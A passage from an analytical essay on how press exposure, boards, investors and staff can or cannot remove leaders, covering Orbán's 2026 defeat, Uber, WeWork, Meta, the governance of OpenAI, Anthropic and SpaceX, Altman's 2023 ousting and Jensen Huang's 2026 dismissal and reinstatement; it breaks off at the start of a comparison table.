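Four days after the election, Orbán said that widespread reports about the wealth of businessmen close to Fidesz had probably contributed to his defeat, according to Reuters. He did not say whether the reports were accurate. A defeated leader may prefer to blame the press, but he was also conceding that a media empire built over sixteen years had failed to drown the reports out. Exposure continued up to the vote. Levy (2026), in *Peter Magyar wins a landslide victory in the Hungarian general election*, gives weight to revelations that the foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, had been passing information to Moscow after European Council meetings.

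Nobody has measured how many votes these stories changed. Many similar stories appeared before the 2022 election, which Fidesz won easily, so reporting alone cannot explain why it lost in 2026.

The economy better explains why voters turned against Orbán. Political Capital's *Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint report by six Hungarian civil society groups, dates the change to autumn 2022, a few months after his last victory, when most voters began to feel that their living standards were falling. From 2023 Hungary had the highest inflation in the European Union, and health care and schools deteriorated. Corruption may also have become harder to forgive then, since readers were learning how others got rich while they themselves were getting poorer.

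However, inflation peaked in early 2023, a year before Magyar appeared, and the older opposition parties gained little from it. This is the best argument that the insider mattered. Political Capital considers it decisive that the discontented majority became organised, and credits a strong leader and a grassroots movement that reached into the countryside. It judges that campaigning in person across the country was more powerful than the government's information machinery.

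Online video let Magyar get around television. Fidesz could buy attention online too until October 2025, when Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in Europe. Pro-government actors had accounted for 87% of the €10.6 million spent on such advertising in Hungary over about the previous year. After that, Fidesz politicians posted two to three times as much as Tisza's but got half as many interactions, according to monitoring cited by Political Capital. A company run by a Fidesz ally had also paid for AI-generated videos smearing Magyar, which the Reuters Institute says were displayed an estimated 650 million times. In *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, Political Capital concludes that such AI-generated scares mainly reinforced existing views.

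Turnout rose from 70.2% in 2022 to 79.6% in 2026, the highest in the Hungarian Central Statistical Office's figures (*Parliamentary Elections in Hungary 2026*, 2026). Participation rose most where Tisza expected to do well, although people had long assumed that high turnout helped Fidesz (Gizińska, *Elections in Hungary*, 2026).

Tisza seems to have grown mostly by attracting people who had not voted for Fidesz. Between June 2024 and April 2026 it added about two million votes, while Fidesz gained some 400,000. A pre-election poll by Medián (2026) found that 6% of Fidesz's 2024 voters had switched to Tisza, which would be only about 120,000 people. Many disillusioned supporters may have left Fidesz earlier, during the pardon scandal, and the poll would have missed them. Even so, exposure and discontent seem to have helped Tisza in those two years mainly by bringing out people who already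 disliked the government or had stopped voting.

None of this would have mattered if officials had falsified the count. The campaign was unfair. Fidesz had redrawn constituencies and abolished spending limits, and its appointees dominated the National Election Commission. But party delegates sat in many polling stations, and international observers rated the voting positively at 99% of the stations they visited. Orbán conceded on election night. Late votes put Tisza ahead of Fidesz in three constituencies, and the authorities recorded the change. Political Capital thinks the government would have had grounds to contest a narrower defeat because of its claims of Ukrainian and EU interference, so the large margin may have protected the count.

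Commentators rank these causes differently. Gizińska reads the vote as a plebiscite on Orbán's whole system of power. Levy stresses economic failure and weariness with corruption, especially among young people, and suggests that a campaign visit by the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, backfired. Political Capital ranks the economy among the main causes. Hispán lists economic stagnation, inflation, poor public services and the pardon scandal. These accounts are compatible, and none of the commentators treats journalism as a sufficient cause. The economy best explains why 2026 differed from 2022, and Magyar best explains why angry voters backed a single party able to win. The 444.hu story arguably contributed to the result by prompting Magyar to speak. Without it he might have stayed inside the system, though another scandal could have led someone else to defect.

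### What delayed the effect of exposure, and what delivered it

Media capture probably delayed the consequences of exposure for years. Fidesz won two-thirds majorities in 2018 and 2022 although anyone with an internet connection could read about the fortunes of people close to Orbán. A divided opposition, a better economy before 2022 and an electoral system that inflated victories also contributed to the delay. Novák's fall shows that capture never fully protected Fidesz politicians, and it worked less well once voters' own experience contradicted the news. By 2026 only 17% of Hungarians surveyed by the Reuters Institute trusted the news, the lowest share in 48 countries, and the pro-government brands were among the least trusted.

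More than two years passed between the 444.hu story and Orbán's departure. In that time no prosecutor charged him, and his party never turned on him, unlike South Africa's ruling party, which had turned on Zuma. He lost power in an election held when the law required it, decided by millions of voters who did not owe him their jobs. The new majority has since tried to make the change last. By mid-June 2026 parliament had limited prime ministers to eight years in office, and the government had proposed a bill to reform public media.

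A company chief faces no scheduled election, so staff and customers may turn against him, as Hungarian voters turned against Orbán, without anyone having to hold a vote. Orbán's electoral rules helped whichever party came first, so they gave Tisza its huge majority as soon as opinion changed. Musk would keep his majority of the votes at SpaceX even if opinion turned against him.

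## Boards, investors, staff and customers: how exposure removes company leaders and what blocks it

Directors, investors, employees and customers can turn against a company chief at any time. A news story threatens the chief only if one of these groups wants to act on it and has some way to put pressure on the chief.

### How a story reaches a chief executive

Press exposure makes it riskier for directors to do nothing about a chief executive they could dismiss. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignored signs that the company was breaking the law. Such suits seldom succeed because shareholders have to prove bad faith, but front-page coverage makes it hard for directors to claim they did not know about the problem.

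Investors who lose confidence can sell their shares, but the leader stays unless the new owners want a change and have the votes to make one. Investors have much more power when the company needs money, because they can refuse to provide any until the leader goes.

Employees can resign, refuse work or organise. Customers can leave, as hundreds of thousands did in early 2017, when a campaign accused the ride-hailing company Uber of profiting from a taxi strike. Customers of a frontier model could probably switch fairly easily too, since several companies sell similar models.

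### What press coverage changed in Russia

Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales studied corporate governance violations in Russia from 1999 to 2002 and found that foreign press coverage made companies more likely to reverse them. They estimated that one more article in the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal raised the probability of a reversal by five percentage points. Four more articles would add 20 points if each had the same effect, though later articles probably matter less.

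Coverage worked only when the conduct broke widely accepted norms. This seriously limits what coverage can do at AI companies, because few such norms exist there yet. Most readers would probably object if a chief executive built a secret loyalty into a model. They might disagree about whether it was wrong to use an unreleased model to plan the company's lobbying, and a chief executive can keep the job when opinion is divided.

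The Hermitage fund lobbied for press coverage because it held shares in the companies. The big investors in an AI company may instead prefer silence if they think a scandal would cost them more than the misconduct does.

### Who finds corporate fraud, and what it costs them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who first exposes misconduct at large American companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept only those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed weak cases, such as those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 alleged frauds, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the revelations.

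| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US markets | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

When the researchers weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed, the journalists' share rose to 24%, so the press seems to matter most in the biggest cases. Companies' share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the revelation, a drop that directors and investors would find hard to ignore.

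The study may give journalists too much credit or too little. The researchers credited them only when an article attributed the information to nobody else, but an employee might still have secretly tipped off the reporter. On the other hand, a reporter who drew wide attention to an auditor's little-noticed finding got no credit. The frauds are also only alleged, because every case ended without a court verdict.

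Journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely than comparable colleagues to move to a better job. Employees fared much worse. They did not identify themselves in 45% of the cases they revealed. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, there was a claim that the company had fired the person, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Employees were more willing to take the risk when they could be paid for it. A US law lets people who report fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and health care companies do a lot of business with the government. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Since 2010 the SEC has also paid people who report securities violations. An engineer who revealed that an AI company's leaders were using a model to gain political power might not qualify for either reward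 unless the scheme also cheated the government or investors.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They compared former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with other companies after the firm collapsed. The former clients came under extra scrutiny, so frauds that had already begun there were more likely to surface.

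If journalists first reveal 13% of the frauds that surface, and a third of all frauds surface, then journalists first reveal about 4% of all frauds. This figure is rough because the two studies define and count fraud differently. Misuse of a frontier model may be even harder to find, since it doesn't have to leave a trace in the accounts for a new auditor to notice.

### Kalanick, Neumann and Zuckerberg

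Entrepreneur Middle East's *From Steve Jobs to Jensen Huang* lists seven technology founders who lost their positions. Travis Kalanick of Uber and Adam Neumann of WeWork, an office rental company, left under pressure from investors, and neither returned.

In February 2017 a former Uber engineer, Susan Fowler, wrote on her blog about sexual harassment at the company. The New York Times then investigated its culture and reported that Uber used software to evade officials who were trying to catch illegal rides. In June five investors demanded in a letter that the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign, and he did so within hours.

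Kalanick's position had looked strong because he could fill three extra board seats and other early insiders with high-vote shares had generally supported him. But he did not hold a majority of the votes himself. The Times reported that the five investors had about 40%, and according to a lawsuit that one of them brought that August, Kalanick had about 16%. Uber was also losing billions of dollars a year and depended on private investors. When the Japanese investment company SoftBank put in new money in January 2018, the deal also ended high-vote shares.

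Neumann had many more votes, with 20 for each of his high-vote shares when WeWork filed to list in August 2019. The company's own filing disclosed much of the damaging information, including that he had leased buildings to WeWork and charged it $5.9 million for the right to the word "We". In September the Wall Street Journal also reported his erratic behaviour. Investors would not buy at anything near the $47 billion at which SoftBank had valued the company, and a $6 billion bank loan depended on the offering. Neumann resigned on 24 September and agreed to cut his votes to three per share.

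Mark Zuckerberg faced exposure at least as serious. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, based on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. The documents showed that Facebook's researchers had found Instagram harmful to some teenage girls, and that the company exempted millions of prominent users from some of its rules. Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram that month, and Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in October, but Zuckerberg remained chief executive.

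Zuckerberg controlled well over half the votes, so a falling share price alone could not remove him. The company did not need outside funding, and it spent over $40 billion buying back its own shares in 2021. Its revenue grew by more than a third that year, so advertisers had not deserted it. In 2022 the shares lost almost two-thirds of their value, mostly for reasons other than the exposure. Zuckerberg cut costs and dismissed 11,000 employees, but he kept his job.

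The need for new money best explains Neumann's departure, because he had the votes to refuse and left anyway. It is a less certain explanation for Kalanick's, since the investors who opposed him already held a lot of votes. Zuckerberg, unlike either man, had both a voting majority and a profitable company, so we cannot tell from his survival which of these protected him. The accusations also differed, since most of the stories about Uber and WeWork concerned their founders' behaviour, while the Facebook Files were mainly about what the company's products did to people.

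A company's need for money can also protect its leader, because it gives power to funders who may want the leader to stay, as Sam Altman's backers did when OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023.

### Who can remove the leader at five AI companies

The arrangements in the table come from company documents. SpaceX's figure is from the later version of its filing, which the Council of Institutional Investors used. The figures for Meta and for Alphabet, Google's parent, reflect their recent statements to shareholders.

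| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who holds the votes | Special body | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's directors, whom the OpenAI Foundation appoints | The foundation chooses the directors although it owns only about a quarter of the shares | The foundation, a nonprofit | Private in October 2026 |
| Anthropic | The board, most of whose members a trust elects | The seven co-founders, with 50.1% on general matters | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Listed in November 2026 |
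| Google | Alphabet's board | The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half | None | Listed since 2004 |
| Meta | The board, in form | Zuckerberg, with about three-fifths | None | Listed since 2012 |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Only holders of Class B shares | Musk, with 85.1% | None | Listed in June 2026 |

At SpaceX, damaging facts about Musk would have to persuade Musk himself to act, or someone outside the company, such as a prosecutor. Investors can't threaten to withhold money soon either, because SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its largest customers include the US government, which could cancel contracts but would struggle to replace SpaceX's rockets.

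Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could use his majority of shareholder votes to replace them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is a hired manager, and the board could dismiss him over a scandal if Page and Brin agreed or stayed out of it. Exposure could therefore work quite well against Pichai, but it would work poorly if the founders were the ones misusing Google's models.

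OpenAI has no controlling founder. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) described a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and to keep it under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025. The nonprofit can replace the directors of the business, so in principle an exposé could quickly lead to a dismissal. But when the structure took effect, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards. If they had declined to act as directors of the business, they would have to overrule themselves as directors of the nonprofit.

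Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, but can remove and replace the directors they elect. After a scandal, determined trustees could probably force him out by choosing four directors willing to dismiss him.

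The co-founders hold their 50.1% through a company in which each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amodei therefore needs at least three of the other six to back him to direct those votes. His co-founders might side with the trust if a story implicated him alone, but if it implicated all seven, the trust would be the main check left inside the company.

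In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The staff might therefore decide the outcome of a dispute. A story that shocked them could deprive the founders of the allies they needed, while one they saw as an unfair attack could help the founders defeat the trustees. The trust is also not fully independent in practice. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic can put Amodei's sister Daniela, its president, on the committee that nominates directors because it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules.

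Public shareholders have little say. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could make it harder to remove directors by a shareholder vote, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, and the founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the design to that of the New York Times, whose controlling family elects most of its directors through special shares. Special shares that protect a newsroom from investors who dislike its reporting can also protect executives when reporting turns investors against them.

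Amodei presents the arrangement as a protection for safety. On the day of the listing, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's AI systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors would have trouble forcing him to release a dangerous model, but they would also have trouble removing him for misusing one.

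Anthropic could still need investors' money. The Tech Portal puts its commitments, mostly for computing, at about $895 billion, of which about $70 billion falls due within 12 months. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and share sales in November raised roughly another $105 billion. Together that is more than three times what it owes in the coming year but only about a quarter of the total. Revenue or investors will have to cover the rest. Investors would have little leverage over Anthropic's founders right after the listing, but more if growth fell short a few years later.

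Even if investors had the power to remove a leader, they might not use it as Uber's investors did. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and three other companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing, so they would lose business if a scandal slowed the company down.

### What OpenAI's staff could and could not change

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Altman wrote that he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back.

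Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. This did not require a board vote or a court ruling. The terms offended a norm that most readers share and alarmed the engineers OpenAI wanted to recruit, and OpenAI gave up little by dropping them. Altman and the executives whose names were on the documents kept their jobs.

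Even so, the change made later exposure easier, because former employees now had less to lose by speaking to reporters. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled concerns about the company's leaders in "The OpenAI Files". Nolan noted that news outlets had already published much of the material. Altman kept his job after that as well.

The 2026 dispute was about political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against AI regulation. On 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave employees a preview of a blog post about AI policy, according to Lovely's account for Semafor, which used leaked messages from the company's internal Slack. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Emirati newspaper's summary of that account,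 describes a wave of anger among engineers and researchers, who warned that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talent to Anthropic. Brockman decided not to pay the remaining $25 million and said he regretted the effect on the company.

Semafor's story came too late to affect the outcome, but earlier publicity may have helped, since American committees of this kind have to disclose their donors and the staff were worried about how the donations looked. The staff also had advantages that a newspaper lacks, because they could see one another's complaints on Slack and a rival was ready to hire them.

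The employees had asked Brockman to stop funding a campaign but had not asked him to leave. He gave up a payment and kept his authority. That August he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at the company was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

Employees who took their concerns outside the company did much worse. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes how security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones a week before OpenAI fired them in simultaneous meetings. Some of them had set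 their messages to disappear.

Safety team members fired by OpenAI published a letter, and the company answered with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had allegedly mishandled, and that they had warned colleagues about new designs that would make AI systems harder to understand. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns. A company can have good reasons to guard its model designs, but if the same rules and phone checks applied to an employee with proof of misconduct, a reporter would find that employee very hard to reach.

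AI companies have begun to allow selected outsiders inside access on agreed terms. Anthropic is giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's, though it has told its employees not to share the designs of its models with them. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. These outsiders can see far more than a reporter, but METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

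## Removed and reinstated: Sam Altman in 2023 and Jensen Huang in 2026

Directors can demand to see almost anything inside their own company, so it should be harder to hide information from them than from a reporter or a visiting researcher. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman after reading evidence that the public had not seen, and within five days they agreed to take him back. The New Yorker published much of that evidence in April 2026, and Altman kept his job. In November 2026, Nvidia's directors dismissed Jensen Huang after newspaper reports about him, then reinstated him eleven days later.

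Neither man could protect himself by voting. Altman held no shares in OpenAI in 2023. Huang owns about 3.6% of Nvidia, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (2026), and Nvidia has no special class of shares that would give him extra votes. Both men were reinstated because others depended on them.

### A dismissal without an explanation

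In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. Investors had no seats on it, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On Friday 17 November four of the six directors voted to remove Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples. Greg Brockman, who was removed as chairman at the same time, resigned from the company that evening.

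The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication, not because of malfeasance or anything to do with OpenAI's finances, safety or security. Employees had now heard a vague accusation from the directors and a senior manager's assurance that the worst explanations were wrong.

The board first made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. On Sunday night it replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. They complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its allegations.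 Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

Microsoft had assured OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for all of them, which removed most of the usual risk of resigning in protest. Staying would arguably have cost them more than leaving, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and few expected the sale to go ahead without Altman.

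Late on 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. The old board could have refused, since its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission and neither a court nor investors had overruled them. But if the staff had left, the board would have controlled a nearly empty company while Altman built frontier models at Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

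Altman regained his board seat only in March 2024, on the day OpenAI published a summary of a review that the new directors had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, but no conduct that required his removal.

### What later came out

The old board's reasons became public gradually. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had not found that concerns about product safety led to the dismissal.

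The New Yorker published the fullest account, an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, on 6 April 2026. They had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained internal memos in which Sutskever accused Altman of a pattern of lying. They also drew on private notes that Dario Amodei kept at OpenAI before he left to co-found Anthropic. According to Farrow and Marantz, WilmerHale never produced a written report, so most people could read only the summary.

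Altman replied in a blog post later that week, after someone had thrown a firebomb at his home. He called the article incendiary, a word he soon regretted. He admitted that his habit of avoiding conflict had caused pain at OpenAI and that he had handled the dispute with the old board badly. His accusers Sutskever and Amodei both now run competing companies, which gave readers some reason to check their claims, but much of the material dated from before they were competitors.

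OpenAI's board kept Altman, and an investigation of the company by state attorneys general had not led to his removal by November 2026. One court had an opportunity to remove him. Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose, and eventually asked the court to remove both men from their posts.

*Musk v. OpenAI* produced evidence that a reporter could not have compelled. Sutskever testified under oath that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo, and that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly to Altman. The court also released parts of Brockman's 2017 journal, in which he wrote that it would be a lie to claim to be committed to the nonprofit and then convert it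 within months. OpenAI said that Musk had taken the entries out of context.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The case had made a great deal public, but the court did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had done what Musk alleged.

By 2026 nobody who could remove Altman seemed to want to. Sutskever, who had wanted new leadership in 2023 and held one of the board's six votes, had left the company, as had Murati. Most of the directors had joined after Altman's return. The New Yorker made a much better public case against Altman than the old board had, but published it more than two years after the directors who believed that case had lost their seats.

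### Nvidia's board lets Huang go

In early November 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed a businesswoman close to Huang was passing information to Beijing. She had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought advanced Nvidia chips and faced accusations of illegally shipping them to China. Megaspeed denied this, and China called the spying allegations unsubstantiated, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. Huang admitted to an affair with her but says he did not believe she was a spy.

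The board announced an independent investigation on 8 November and had hired outside lawyers by 10 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). On 11 November the Times reported that Huang had also had a relationship with an executive who reported to him, which appeared to break Nvidia's code of conduct. The directors accepted his resignation that day and announced it the next morning without giving a reason. They had less need to explain themselves than OpenAI's board did, because newspapers had already reported the problem.

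Nvidia depended on Huang far more than one would expect from his 3.6% stake. He had 60 direct reports, and Brian Colello, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told the Los Angeles Times that the company appeared to have done little succession planning. The board had never had a chair until it appointed Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, when Huang left, according to secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO; CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* (2026).

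### Eleven days of pressure

Huang's supporters published an open letter asking the board to reinstate him while the investigation continued, arguing that suspicion or association alone could not justify ending his leadership. Financial Express' *'Bring Jensen back'* reports that about 172,000 people had signed by 16 November, including some 8,600 who said they worked at Nvidia, about a fifth of its staff. Rediff's *Over 1.75 Lakh Signatures, Including Elon Musk, Demand Jensen Huang's Reinstatement* (2026) notes that the organisers did not verify the signatories' identities.

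Musk signed too. He warned that many of Nvidia's supply deals were handshake agreements with Huang, not written contracts, and that the company would lose some of them without him. Musk is hardly neutral, since his companies buy Nvidia's chips, but if he was right, part of Nvidia's business depended on Huang personally.

Other supporters worked in private. One ally told the Financial Times that a "war room" of Silicon Valley executives would seek White House support, according to Head Topics' *Elon Musk, Uber co-founder among 158,000 calling for Jensen Huang's return*. Two major shareholders, Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker, urged the board to keep its options open. But the administration was divided, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia needed a dramatic shake-up and a chief executive from outside the company.

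On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told CNBC that the board had decided not to reinstate Huang. Nvidia's share price suggests how expensive investors thought that decision was. The prices below come from Scripps News and WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, and the two approximate prices are calculated from the percentage changes reported there.

| When | Price of one Nvidia share |
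|---|---|
| Record high, October 2026 | $239.24 |
| Last close before the resignation became public, 11 November | About $174 |
| Lowest price on 12 November | $148.80 |
| Afternoon of 12 November | $165.75 |
| Last close before Huang's return, 20 November | About $125 |
| Close on 23 November, the day of his return | $165.05 |

Nvidia's shares had lost about 5% by the afternoon of the day it announced the resignation, and they lost roughly another quarter over the following week. When Huang returned, they rose back to almost exactly their price that afternoon. Other AI companies' shares had fallen too, so Huang's absence cannot explain the whole decline. The rebound is better evidence that investors thought they needed him, although some may have bought because the White House had just shown that it would support Nvidia.

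Millions of people who had never chosen to invest in Nvidia shared those losses, because the company makes up about 7% of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. That gave the government its own reason to want Huang back.

### The White House and the directors

President Trump had urged Huang to stay even before the board accepted his resignation, according to a New York Times report relayed by EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang's Resignation* (2026). Trump then suggested that Nvidia hire Tim Cook, the former chief executive of Apple. Mint's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back*, a republished Wall Street Journal account, reports that Trump decided Huang was the better choice after watching the market and hearing from Musk and other executives.

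On Friday 20 November Trump told advisers that he wanted Huang back. According to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, the board was already privately signalling that it was serious about reinstating him, but it wanted to know that the government did not consider him a security risk. On Saturday Todd Blanche, the attorney general, told Trump and Vice President Vance that Huang was neither a target nor a subject of any Justice Department investigation. Officials passed this on to the directors, who wanted Blanche to confirm it himself and asked what Trump would say in public. The White House made clear that its assurances did not cover the former Megaspeed executive.

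Vance, a former venture capitalist, acted as Trump's emissary to the board. The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns* reports that Trump would not say whether he had called into a board meeting, but claimed that he was "represented at the board". On Sunday 22 November the directors questioned Huang for hours, called the White House and voted unanimously to reinstate him.

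Their stated reasons included the government's assurances about national security, which they could hardly have checked. The Times had based its first report on what US intelligence agencies believed, and now the same government was reassuring the board. The president, who gave the assurances, had spent days campaigning for Huang's return and acknowledged that the falling stock market had "probably" affected his thinking.

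Whether Trump changed the directors' minds is less clear. He told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Huang later denied that the president had pressured the board. The CBS News account suggests that the directors had begun to reconsider before the weekend and wanted cover for a decision they were already inclined to make. They still might not have dared to make it without the government's assurances.

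Critics thought the board had surrendered its independence. John Coffee, a corporate governance specialist at Columbia Law School, said it seemed to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House", as Boyle, Green and Trentmann report in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins University compared the reinstatement to "wallpapering over mold". Boyle, Green and Trentmann also report that Nvidia's senior managers learned of the plan only at the last minute.

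Huang's supporters had a fair point about due process, because the board removed him before its investigation was finished, but it also reinstated him before then. Nvidia said that the committee of independent directors would finish its investigation, whose stated subject is whether a foreign intelligence operation targeted Huang. Observer noted that Nvidia did not say whether anyone had investigated his reported relationship with a subordinate, the allegation that most directly concerned the company's own rules.

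### Huang under oath

Huang answered questions from House committee leaders in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and from the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. He made admissions under oath that newspapers could not have forced from him. He told senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He had not told his board or the government about the relationship with the Megaspeed executive, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026).

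Huang also said that he had regularly deleted his correspondence on messaging apps, including messages with Trump, but promised to preserve it from then on, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The article adds that the White House had given him guidance on his testimony. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, said he would demand that Nvidia keep every relevant record, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). That demand cannot recover anything Huang had already deleted.

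Trump had said that a "pretty good investigation" had "exonerated" Huang. But according to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat quoted by AP, Huang told the House committees that no federal investigator had questioned anyone at Nvidia about his situation. People with direct knowledge of the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Blanche's assessment rested on months of cooperation between Nvidia and the Justice Department over suspected smuggling by two Nvidia customers. Both accounts can be true if investigators looked into the customers but did not ask Huang's colleagues about him.

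Huang denied wrongdoing over exports. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China, and that he had given the former Megaspeed executive no confidential information. Lawmakers from both parties doubted parts of his account. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, and the lawmakers said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors.

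Republicans on the committee criticised Huang although their president had campaigned for him. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he failed to appear on 17 December. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, and Meeks, who was in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, planned further hearings. He wanted to hear from board members as well as administration officials, so the directors may yet have to explain under oath why they changed their minds.

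An analyst quoted in CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* said lawmakers were raising doubts about how long the reinstatement would last. Congress cannot dismiss Huang, but it can keep uncovering facts that make it harder for Nvidia to keep him. The California subpoena of 19 November also remained in force.

Nvidia's internal reforms were less independent than they first looked. On 23 November Nvidia said its new chief compliance officer would report to a committee of the board. A week later, according to WXXI News, it said the officer would report to Huang as well as the board. Huang also told the Senate that he was making the chief security officer report directly to him. That may give security more weight inside Nvidia, but both officers might have to report a problem with Huang while answering to him.

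### The three events side by side

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | The New Yorker, April 2026 | Nvidia, November 2026 |
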